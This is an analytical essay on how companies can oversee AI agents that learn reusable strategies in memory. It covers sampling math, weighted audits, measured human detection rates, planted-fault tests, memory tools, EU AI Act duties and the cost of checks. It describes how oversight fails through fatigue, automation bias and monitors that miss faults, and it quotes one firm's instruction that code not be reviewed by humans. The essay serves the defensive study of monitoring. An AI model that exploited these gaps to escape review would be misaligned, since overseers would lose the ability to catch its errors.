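The clerk should also read the train case and say what she would do before she sees that the rule would refund the ticket. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own.

A specific question may draw out more of her knowledge than a request for approval. In a demonstration from the data company Snowflake, *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a user complained that an agent's count of orders looked too high. A language model examined the agent's work and flagged that the count might include test orders. Instead of writing a rule itself, it asked whether to exclude them, and a person who knew the data confirmed which orders were tests. After three lessons were approved this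 way, the agent's accuracy on 33 new questions rose from 48% to 100%. Snowflake sells the tools and built the synthetic test around three rules that the agent lacked, so the gain shows only that correct lessons help an agent that needs exactly those lessons. The format would still suit the refund rule, because the question "Can two equal charges be separate purchases?" would probably remind her of tickets.

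### Which items to inspect

| Design | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every strategy | She has a chance to stop each fault before the agent uses it | Her attention may fall as the number grows |
| A person inspects a random sample | The results support an estimate of the overall fault rate | Most faults stay in memory |
| A person inspects the items that an automatic check flags | She finds more faults per hour if the check is good | She never sees the faults that the check misses |

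Having people approve every strategy is practical when there are few strategies and each affects a lot of work. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*, Joshi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a model revise the instructions for agents that plan, carry out and review tasks. Before adopting each edit, people checked that it described a general procedure and contained no answers to particular tasks.

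Sending more actions to a human reviewer can make a system less safe when the reviewer already gets hundreds of requests a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The first reviewer reads each request carefully, but by the 300th request the second is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a harmful action late in the queue gets through.

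A company that samples must also choose between sampling strategies and sampling their uses. The refund rule is a single entry in memory, so a sample of entries could easily omit it even if the agent applies it every hour. A sample of uses includes frequently used strategies more often, and it shows the clerk real outcomes. If one in ten of the rule's refunds is wrong, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refund. But a strategy that the agent hasn't used yet can only appear in a sample of entries.

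### How many items to inspect

Let p be the share of items that are faulty, d the probability that the reviewer recognises a fault in an item she inspects, and n the number of items she inspects. Each randomly chosen item leads to a discovery with probability pd. The chance that none of the n items does so is (1 − pd)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − pd), which is roughly 3/(pd) when pd is small.

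| Reviewer's detection rate, d | Items needed at p = 10% | At p = 2% | At p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 149 | 598 |
| 70% | 42 | 213 | 855 |
| 40% | 74 | 373 | 1,497 |
| 13.6% | 219 | 1,100 | 4,404 |

The formula assumes that the memory is much larger than the sample. In a memory of 300 strategies with six faulty ones, a perfect reviewer needs to check only 117, because each sound strategy she rules out makes the next one slightly more likely to be faulty.

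The formula also gives an upper limit on the fault rate when an inspection finds no faults. If the clerk never misses a fault and finds none in 149 items, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all items are faulty. If she catches only 70% of faults, the limit rises to 2.8%, and if she catches only 13.6%, it rises to almost 15%.

Finding one faulty strategy is much easier than removing all of them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 strategies in a memory are faulty, and d is 70%. A clerk who checks a random sample of 213 can be fairly confident of finding at least one faulty strategy. But on average the sample contains only about four, and she recognises about three of them. The other 17 or so stay in memory unless the company uses what she found to search for more, for instance by looking for every rule that moves money without outside confirmation.

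Even if she reads all 1,000, she finds 14 on average and misses six. The chance that she finds all 20 is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Sampling is therefore more useful for detecting a problem in the admission process than for cleaning up the memory afterwards.

### Estimating errors from flagged and audited items

Flagged items give a biased estimate of the error rate, because the automatic check selected them for looking wrong. However many of them the clerk inspects, the estimate leaves out the errors that the check missed. She can correct this by also inspecting some of the items that passed, as long as the company records how likely each item was to be chosen for inspection.

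Pinterest uses human spot-checks when it reviews images and text on its platform. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores each item for signs of low quality. Items that score below a threshold pass automatically, and people review the rest. Staff also audit a sample of the items that passed, and the system stores the audit probability, q, with each result. Each audited item gets a weight of 1/q, so if staff audit one passed item in 20, each audited item stands for 20.

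The share of low-quality items that slipped through is then estimated as

(total weight of faulty items that passed) / (total weight of all faulty items found).

The same arithmetic works for an agent's strategies. Suppose the billing agent applies stored strategies 1,000 times in a week. An automatic check flags 100 of these uses, and the clerk reviews them all. Of the 900 that passed, she also audits a fifth of the refunds, because wrong refunds are harder to undo, and a twentieth of the rest.

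| Group | Uses | q | Reviewed | Wrong uses found | Weight | Estimated wrong uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 1 | 100 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Passed, refunds | 300 | 0.2 | 60 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Passed, other | 600 | 0.05 | 30 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | – | 190 | 33 | – | 60 |

The weighted estimate of the error rate is 6%. Counting only the flagged items would give 30%, pooling all the reviews without weights would give 17%, and assuming that everything that passed was right would give 3%. By the weighted estimate, the automatic check missed half of the errors, 30 out of 60.

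The estimate is fragile because a single wrong use in the last group accounts for a third of it. One error in 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 17%, or between one and about 100 errors in 600 uses. Raising q for that group would narrow the range. The weights can't correct the estimate if nobody audits a group, because q is then zero, or if the clerk picks the cases that interest her, because q is then unknown. They also don't correct for errors she misses. If she recognises 70% of errors in every group, the corrected estimate is about 86, not 60.

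In production, Gao and colleagues' model raised the share of items that passed automatically from 20.5% to 42.0%. The estimated miss rate fell slightly, to 13.2%, so about one in eight low-quality items still passed. Pinterest could know this only from the audits. The researchers limit very large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

They also found that learning only from visible errors can make a model much worse. In one offline test, they assumed that the lowest-scoring half of the items would pass. A model retrained on a random sample of reviewed items missed 15.6% of the low-quality items, while one retrained on the observed errors missed 71.9%. The test covered only one month and one kind of quality judgement, but it suggests that an agent should not learn only from the cases that a check has flagged.

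### How reliable reviewers are

Xiong and colleagues used a strict filter in place of human review in their experiments. Unlike real reviewers, the filter had the correct answers to compare with. Recent evidence suggests that human reviewers' detection rates can be very low.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

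The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic classifier to replace the requests, and reports that the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it allowed (5%). Reviewing the classifier's decisions would therefore have added little, because the testers also missed most of the commands that it missed.

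Users pay more attention to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. We can't tell from this figure whether they reject the right plans, but it is some reason to present a stored strategy as a plan for a particular case rather than as another request to click through.

Experience changes how people supervise an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more, so some may be replacing routine approval with closer attention at particular moments.

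Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, also depends on the design of the review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A form that lets the clerk approve a rule with one click but requires a written paragraph to reject it therefore encourages false acceptances.

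More checking helps only if it targets the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people wrote short Python functions with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the supplied checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

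One function had to total a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the silent defects, participants went beyond the required checks in 65 tasks, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and misread it in five of those. A clerk who tests the refund rule by rereading the café case could miss a defect in the same way.

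Detection also varied with the person and the fault. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, while the rate for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%. Such variation limits the value of a second reading. If ten of the 20 faulty strategies are easy to recognise (d = 75%) and ten are hard (d = 8%), two full readings leave about nine, nearly all of them hard ones. If all 20 had the average rate of 41.5%, two readings would leave about seven. A reviewer with different knowledge, such as someone who has worked for a railway, may help more than a second reading by the same clerk.

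Faults were common in this study, but a well-kept memory should contain few, and people can miss things because they are rare. In a 2005 experiment modelled on baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. The evidence on agents is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

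### Measuring detection with planted faults

A company can estimate d for its own reviewers by mixing strategies with known faults into their ordinary work and counting how many they reject. If a reviewer rejects 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 88%. At a fault rate of 2%, the sample needed could range from 169 to 325 items, so testing with 20 faulty strategies gives only a rough estimate.

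The company should also record why the clerk rejects each item, since a clerk who rejected everything would appear to catch every bad one. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) takes this precaution when testing automatic and AI checks on scientific code. Its benchmark contains 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. The checks stopped 64 of the defects. One reviewing agent rejected 46 of the 65 and gave the planted defect as its reason in 44 cases. The clean changes were meant to measure false rejections, but most objections to them identified real weaknesses. Someone therefore has to check the items that are assumed to be sound.

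Planted faults must also resemble the real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. People may miss different kinds of errors, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers. But the fault in the refund rule is also an omission, so a company that plants only wrong amounts and forbidden tools could greatly overestimate the clerk's chance of finding it. A better test would delete the requirement for the provider's confirmation from a sound version of the rule.

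The company has to compromise on how often to plant faults. If one item in five is planted, the clerk will expect them and look harder than usual, which inflates d. If one in 50 is planted, she has to review 1,000 items before the company has 20 results. The agent must never be able to use a planted strategy. Anthropic's experiment avoided this by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the command did nothing.

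### Tools for inspecting an agent's memory

Many agents give people little chance to review what is stored. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 developers who use coding agents. Ten usually checked the memory only after something had gone wrong. One opened an agent's memory during the interview and found more than 1,000 lines, many of them details of past runs.

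The researchers then built MemoSync, which makes memory visible throughout a task:

- Before the task, it proposes new entries and saves only those that the developer approves. Each has a scope: one session, one project or all of the developer's work.
- It then lists the entries that the agent will receive and how it expects the agent to use each one. The developer can add or remove entries.
- During the task, the agent cites entries as it applies them, and the developer can stop it at a citation and correct it.
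- Afterwards, a separate model call reports whether each entry shaped the work, whether the agent violated it, or whether it had no visible effect.

When an entry moves to another project, MemoSync shows its original wording, a general version and a version adapted to the new project. For the refund rule, a similar display could put the café case, the general rule and its use on train tickets side by side, and make the lost condition easier to notice.

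In a controlled study, 132 participants built two web applications over four sessions. A third of them used MemoSync, a third had an agent with automatic memory, and a third shared an editable text file with the agent.

| Average result | Automatic memory | Text file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy of participants' beliefs about what was stored | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
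| Match between what was stored and what they wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Times they inspected memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |

Participants with the text file could read everything in it, yet they knew the least about what the agent had stored. Access was evidently not enough, and showing people a few relevant entries at a time helped. MemoSync's users inspected memory far more often without reporting a higher workload.

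These results don't show how well people find faulty strategies, because the study planted no faults and relied on participants' own ratings of how closely the stored content matched their wishes. When the researchers counted an entry's scope as well as its content, MemoSync's advantage over automatic memory was not statistically significant. MemoSync already led in task scores in the first session. Zhang and colleagues attribute this early lead to better capture and selection of useful entries, so human review may account for only part of the lead. The audit after each task uses the agent's own model, so it may make the same mistakes.

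Nine other developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One left the agent working while writing a paper and returned to find that the audit had flagged a rule the agent had ignored. Several wanted fewer confirmations for simple instructions and preferences they had already stated. The billing company could reduce confirmations by saving a customer's preferred language automatically, while holding any new rule that moves money until a clerk reviews it.

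### Oversight and feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require human oversight for some of these agents. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that decides whether a customer can have credit would probably count as high-risk, while one that only refunds duplicate charges probably would not.

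Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. The article does not specify a sample size or a minimum detection rate, so a company would need other evidence, such as tests with planted faults, that its reviewers check the output rather than approve it automatically. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

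Article 15(4) deals with something close to the reinforcement loop in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter the market or service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The provision does not limit learning to changes in a model's weights, so it arguably covers an agent that learns by adding to its memory, although a court could read "continue to learn" more narrowly.

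Neither article applies to these systems yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

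## What validation costs and how to divide the effort

Checking stored strategies takes computation and people's time, and can take more than the strategies save. Machine-learning researchers met this difficulty in the 1980s and called it the utility problem. PRODIGY, a planning program that Steven Minton worked on, learned rules about which options to try first and which to skip. Before it used a rule, it had to test whether the rule applied to the current decision. Minton (1988) argued in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* that a rule is useful only if the total benefit of applying it outweighs the total computation these tests require. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) had already stated the same condition in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*.

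A rule is worth keeping if fs > m, where m is the average time it takes to test whether the rule applies, f is the share of tests in which it does, and s is the average time it then saves. Suppose a test takes 2 milliseconds and the rule applies in one test out of 100. The rule then speeds up the program only if it saves more than 200 milliseconds, on average, each time it applies.

PRODIGY monitored its rules as it worked and discarded those that took more time than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991), reviewing Minton's longer account, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated and, with those, solved problems two to three times as fast in three small artificial domains. Zito-Wolf also notes that PRODIGY can wrongly credit useless rules with savings that good rules produced. An agent with five retrieved strategies in its prompt has the same trouble telling which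 one helped.

The drawbacks of stored experience can still outweigh its benefits. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 agents with and without memory as the set of available tools grew.

| Memory | Business workflows passed (454 tasks) | Tokens used | Varied software tasks passed (63 tasks) | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 75.8 million | 12.2% | 100.8 million |
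| Raw records of past attempts | 33.0% | 124.5 million | 7.9% | 184.3 million |
| ReasoningBank (structured lessons) | 36.9% | 150.8 million | 11.1% | 106.8 million |
| MemToolAgent (structured lessons) | 38.6% | 148.0 million | 10.1% | 83.8 million |

On the business workflows, every kind of memory in the table raised the pass rate but used at least 64% more tokens. On the software tasks, the agent with raw records used 83% more tokens and passed about three fewer tasks than the agent without memory. On both sets of tasks, the agent with raw records took slightly less time than the one without memory, so a company needs to measure tokens and time separately. Checking the memory's contents adds to the overhead of having one.

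PRODIGY's calculation of a rule's value did not include harm. Its rules followed logically from a complete and correct theory of its small worlds, so a bad rule mostly wasted time. But the refund rule can cause a customer to lose her train ticket, and a check is valuable to the extent that it prevents such losses.

### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

An admission check costs the same however often the agent later uses the strategy. Suppose the billing company replays the refund rule on 60 past cases, with and without the rule, and each agent run costs 10 cents. The 120 runs cost $12, which is about a tenth of a cent per use if the agent later uses the rule 10,000 times, or $2.40 per use if it uses the rule five times. A reuse check that costs 10 cents would total $1,000 for 10,000 uses and 50 cents for five.

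Thorough admission tests therefore suit strategies that the agent uses often, though they can't replace a reuse check altogether.

The company doesn't know in advance which strategies the agent will use often. It could run only the cheapest checks on a new strategy and postpone the $12 replay until the agent has tried to retrieve the strategy three times. Until then, the agent would handle those tasks without it. If the agent never looks for most of its stored strategies again, this saves most of the cost of admitting strategies, but the first few customers who could have had a quick refund must wait.

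Human time is harder to budget for than computation. A company can buy more computation within minutes, but training another clerk takes weeks, and clerks miss more errors when they are tired.

### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the probability that a strategy is wrong for the present task, d the probability that the check detects this, and L the loss that the company avoids by stopping a wrong use. Running the check costs c. If the strategy is right, the check still rejects it with probability r, and the company loses the benefit B of using it. On average, the check therefore saves pdL and costs c + (1 − p)rB, so it is worth running when

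pdL > c + (1 − p)rB.

Suppose p = 0.05, d = 0.8, c = $0.10, r = 0.1 and B = $2. The right-hand side is $0.10 + 0.95 × 0.1 × $2 = $0.29. If a wrong use costs $40, perhaps because the railway won't reinstate a cancelled ticket, the check saves an average of $1.60 and is well worth running. If a wrong use costs $2, the average saving is only $0.08, which is less than the $0.29 needed to justify the check. The check breaks even when a wrong use costs $7.25.

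False rejections account for 19 of the 29 cents, so even a free check would not be worth running to catch the $2 error. Halving the false-rejection rate would save almost as much as making the check free.

An average value of p can also hide the cases where a check saves more than it costs. Suppose 10% of matching charges are for tickets, where the refund rule is wrong 41% of the time, and the other 90% are for purchases such as lunches, where it is wrong 1% of the time. The average is still 5%. For the $2 error, the check saves $0.66 per ticket charge and costs $0.22. On each of the other charges, it saves less than $0.02 and costs $0.30, so it is worth running only on tickets.

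The company has to estimate these quantities from its own records. It can estimate p from weighted spot-checks and d from planted faults. The false-rejection rate is the easiest to neglect. The company can measure it by sending a random share of the blocked uses to a clerk and counting how many she would have allowed.

### Errors that would enter memory

The rule treats each use as a separate event, so it understates the value of a check when an undetected error would enter memory and cause more errors. In the simple model of the reinforcement loop, a wrong record raises the agent's error rate from 10% to 90%. If nothing filters the memory, each wrong record therefore causes an average of 0.8 additional errors in the next round, and those cause 0.64 in the round after. The total, including the original error, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5.

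If each error costs $2, preventing the original error saves $10 over time. The value of the check rises from 8 cents to 40 cents, more than its 29-cent cost. The factor of five depends on the model's assumption that the agent retrieves each record about once per round. For a record the agent never retrieves again, the factor is one.

A filter on what enters memory reduces this extra value. If it admits 20% of wrong results and 95% of right ones, the total falls from 5 to about 1.3, and a check before the $2 action is no longer worth its cost. Each check makes the other less necessary, so a company that valued them separately and added the results would overspend.

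The rule can understate B too, because a correct use that the check blocks leaves no successful record to learn from.

### Measured calls, tokens and seconds

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured how much a check added to the running costs of customer-service agents. They gave each agent an interruption budget of one to three optional questions to the user per session. Before the agent asked a question, a second call to the same model compared it with a memory of the user's earlier answers and facts the agent had looked up. This second call could approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it if the user had already answered it or the agent could find the answer itself.

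Review and memory upkeep added an average of 1.8 model calls, about 15,000 tokens and 8 seconds per session. Compared with using the same limits without review, they reduced the burden on users' attention by 12.7%. This measure counts each question and adds a penalty for questions that are hard to read or unnecessary. Task success fell slightly, from 44.7 to 43.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

The review prevented only about one question in every seven sessions, lowering the average from 1.39 questions per session to 1.24. Each prevented question took roughly 12 calls, 100,000 tokens and 53 seconds of review. If the customer has to wait for the review, she saves time only if a typical question would take her more than 53 seconds to read and answer. The remaining questions were somewhat more useful, which the count doesn't measure. But when Zhang and colleagues also counted requests that company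 policy required, such as identity checks, the saving in attention fell to 4.5%.

Limiting the number of questions saved much more. Compared with unlimited questions, a limit of three reduced the attention cost by 36%, and the agents kept about 80% of the performance benefit of asking questions. A limit of one reduced the attention cost by 73%, but the agents kept only 49% of the benefit. All the users in the study were language models that revealed details only when asked, so the figures for real customers may be quite different.

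Extra calls alone did not help. Without the memory, the same review blocked useful and useless questions at similar rates and lowered task success for the same demand on the user's attention. Even with the memory, on shopping tasks it systematically mistook options listed on a product page, such as waist sizes, for the shopper's own preferences.

Zhang and colleagues then required the reviewer to justify every block by citing an earlier answer, naming a tool that would return the answer, or explaining why no answer could change what the agent did. In tests with three models, the share of questions blocked fell from 29% to 10%, and the task score rose from 40.0 to 45.2. The billing company could require its reuse check to cite an order record or policy rule whenever it blocks a refund. The company would need to test the change first, because the same wording seemed to lower scores on retail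 tasks during development, though that estimate was uncertain.

A limit on questions is particularly dangerous for the billing agent because the agents in the study continued without asking once they reached their limit. A billing agent that has used its only question to find out which receipts a customer wants must not then guess how many tickets she bought. The company could exempt the question about tickets from the limit, as the study did with confirmations that policy required.

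At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, 15,000 tokens cost 4.5 cents. Five hundred such sessions a day would use 7.5 million tokens, cost $22.50 and add 67 minutes of waiting in total, or about 8 seconds per session. Checking a fixed policy rule takes milliseconds, while ShieldAgent took about half a minute per case. For an agent like Anti-Persistence, which makes about nine model calls per task, 1.8 more calls would be an increase of about a fifth.

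### When output outgrows human review

Software companies have already had to decide what to do when AI produces more work than people can review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI tools. They analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the product. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

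| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. It seems that people could carefully review only a fairly fixed number, and that most of the extra ones were approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old volume to 32% of a volume 3.1 times as large.

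The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of follow-up fixes both stayed about the same, so quality did not visibly drop. Perhaps the lost human reviews had seldom found anything important, or the AI reviewers caught the same problems. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that has become harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

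Other developers describe the same pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), where they report that AI-assisted work increases the burden of review and can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some companies have given up on human code review, including StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents, quoted in the same study, say that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

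The billing company can work out how much human review it can manage. If the agent reuses stored strategies 500 times a day and a clerk needs two minutes to review each use, reviewing them all takes 1,000 minutes, or 16.7 hours. A 5% sample is 25 uses and takes 50 minutes. The other 475 uses go unreviewed, including, on average, 95% of the wrong ones.

Hiring more clerks would make full review possible but not necessarily worthwhile. At $30 an hour, a two-minute review costs $1. With the other numbers from the $40 example, the cost side of the decision rule rises to $1.19, so a clerk must catch at least 60% of the wrong uses for the review to be worth its cost. A fresh, well-informed clerk might catch that many, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment would fall short, since they missed most of the dangerous commands.

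### A combined procedure for the refund agent

The company can save its costly checks for the uses where a mistake would do most harm. For the billing agent, a reasonable procedure is:

1. When the agent proposes a new strategy, a program checks its format, its permissions and any conflict with policy rules.
2. The strategy stays in quarantine while the company replays it overnight on varied cases, including deliberate purchases. A clerk reads every strategy that moves money, together with the case it came from and a recent case where it would apply.
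3. Before each use, fixed rules check the amount of the refund and the total already refunded.
4. Before any refund, the agent looks up how many purchases the customer made.
5. If the record is missing and the refund would be hard to reverse, the agent asks the customer. If her answer doesn't settle the matter, the case goes to a clerk.
6. For a refund that the company could still cancel, a different model reviews the evidence in the background after the agent has replied.
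7. The agent stores the case as a success only after the review has finished and evidence from outside the agent supports the result.

Step 4 blocks the $5 train refund and allows the café refund. For a market stall without order records, the agent can refund a cheap lunch immediately if the company could charge the customer again later. If the refund would cancel something the customer can't get back, the agent asks first.

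In an ordinary day, the 500 uses might divide as follows.

| Use of a stored strategy | Number | Checks before the agent acts | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or explaining a customer's own records | 400 | Fixed rules | None |
| Refund that the company could recover | 80 | Fixed rules and order record | None |
| Refund that is hard to reverse | 15 | Fixed rules, order record, and a question if the record is missing | 6 minutes for 3 unresolved cases |
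| Refund above $200 | 5 | All of the above and a clerk's approval | 10 minutes |

These urgent reviews take 16 minutes. If the company keeps to its 50-minute limit, the clerk has 34 minutes left for 17 random spot-checks among the other 492 uses. She still reviews 25 uses a day, as in the plain 5% sample, but now sees eight of them in time to prevent a mistake. The random sample shrinks from 5% to about 3.5%, so the estimate of the overall error rate is less precise.

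### What each shortcut gives up

**Running cheap checks first** loses no accuracy if a use must pass every check anyway, but it often saves little. Suppose check A costs a and rejects a share α of uses, and check B costs b and rejects a share β. Running A first costs a + (1 − α)b on average, and running B first costs b + (1 − β)a, so A should go first if a/α < b/β. If the order lookup costs 1 cent and rejects 10% of uses, and a model's review costs 10 cents and rejects 5%, the lookup should go first. The average cost is then 10 cents, compared with 10.95 cents in the reverse order. The difference is small because most uses pass the first check and still need the second. Skipping the model's review for low-stakes uses saves far more.

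**Skipping checks on low-stakes uses** requires a sound measure of the stakes. Ranking uses by dollar amount alone would put the $5 ticket in the safest group, although its owner may be unable to replace it. Sending information to the wrong person can also be serious.

Another weakness of the decision rule is that it uses averages, while a single bad strategy can make many uses fail together. If a faulty rule affects all 80 recoverable refunds in a day, 17 random spot-checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the fault affects only one use a day, the spot-checks will take an average of 29 days to include a case, and detection will take longer if the clerk sometimes misses the fault.

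**Caching**, or saving the result of a check for reuse, works only for facts that hold across cases. The agent can save the fact that a certain railway gives every purchase its own order number, but it must not apply the finding that one customer wanted both of their tickets to the next customer. Each saved result also needs a record of the versions of the strategy, model, tools and policy rules it depends on, so that a change to any of them invalidates it.

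An expiry date limits the damage from changes that nobody notices. Suppose it costs C to repeat a check, and the company does so every T days. Let h be the daily chance of an unnoticed change, u the number of uses per day, and ℓ the average loss each time the agent relies on an out-of-date result. A change goes undetected for T/2 days on average, so the cost per day is roughly

C/T + huℓT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2C/(huℓ)). For a $12 replay, a 1% daily chance of change, 20 uses a day and a loss of $1 per use, the best interval is about 11 days. With 80 uses a day, it is half as long. The formula assumes that changes are rare and that the repeated check always detects them. Even with the best interval, a change would affect about 110 uses on average before the company caught it, so facts on which irreversible actions depend are better looked up afresh each time.

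**Background checks** spare the customer a wait but can finish too late to prevent a mistake. If a refund stays pending for 30 minutes, a 30-second review leaves time to cancel it. A ticket cancellation may take effect at once, so the agent has to finish the check before it acts. A new strategy has to stay in quarantine until its overnight replay is done, because the agent could otherwise use it during the day.

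Storing the result is the one step that can nearly always be delayed, because no customer is waiting for it. The agent can send a refund now and decide tomorrow whether to learn from it. By then, the merchant may have confirmed the error or the customer may have complained. The agent will learn from its correct refunds a day later, and a complaint that arrives after a week will still come too late to stop the agent from storing a wrong one.
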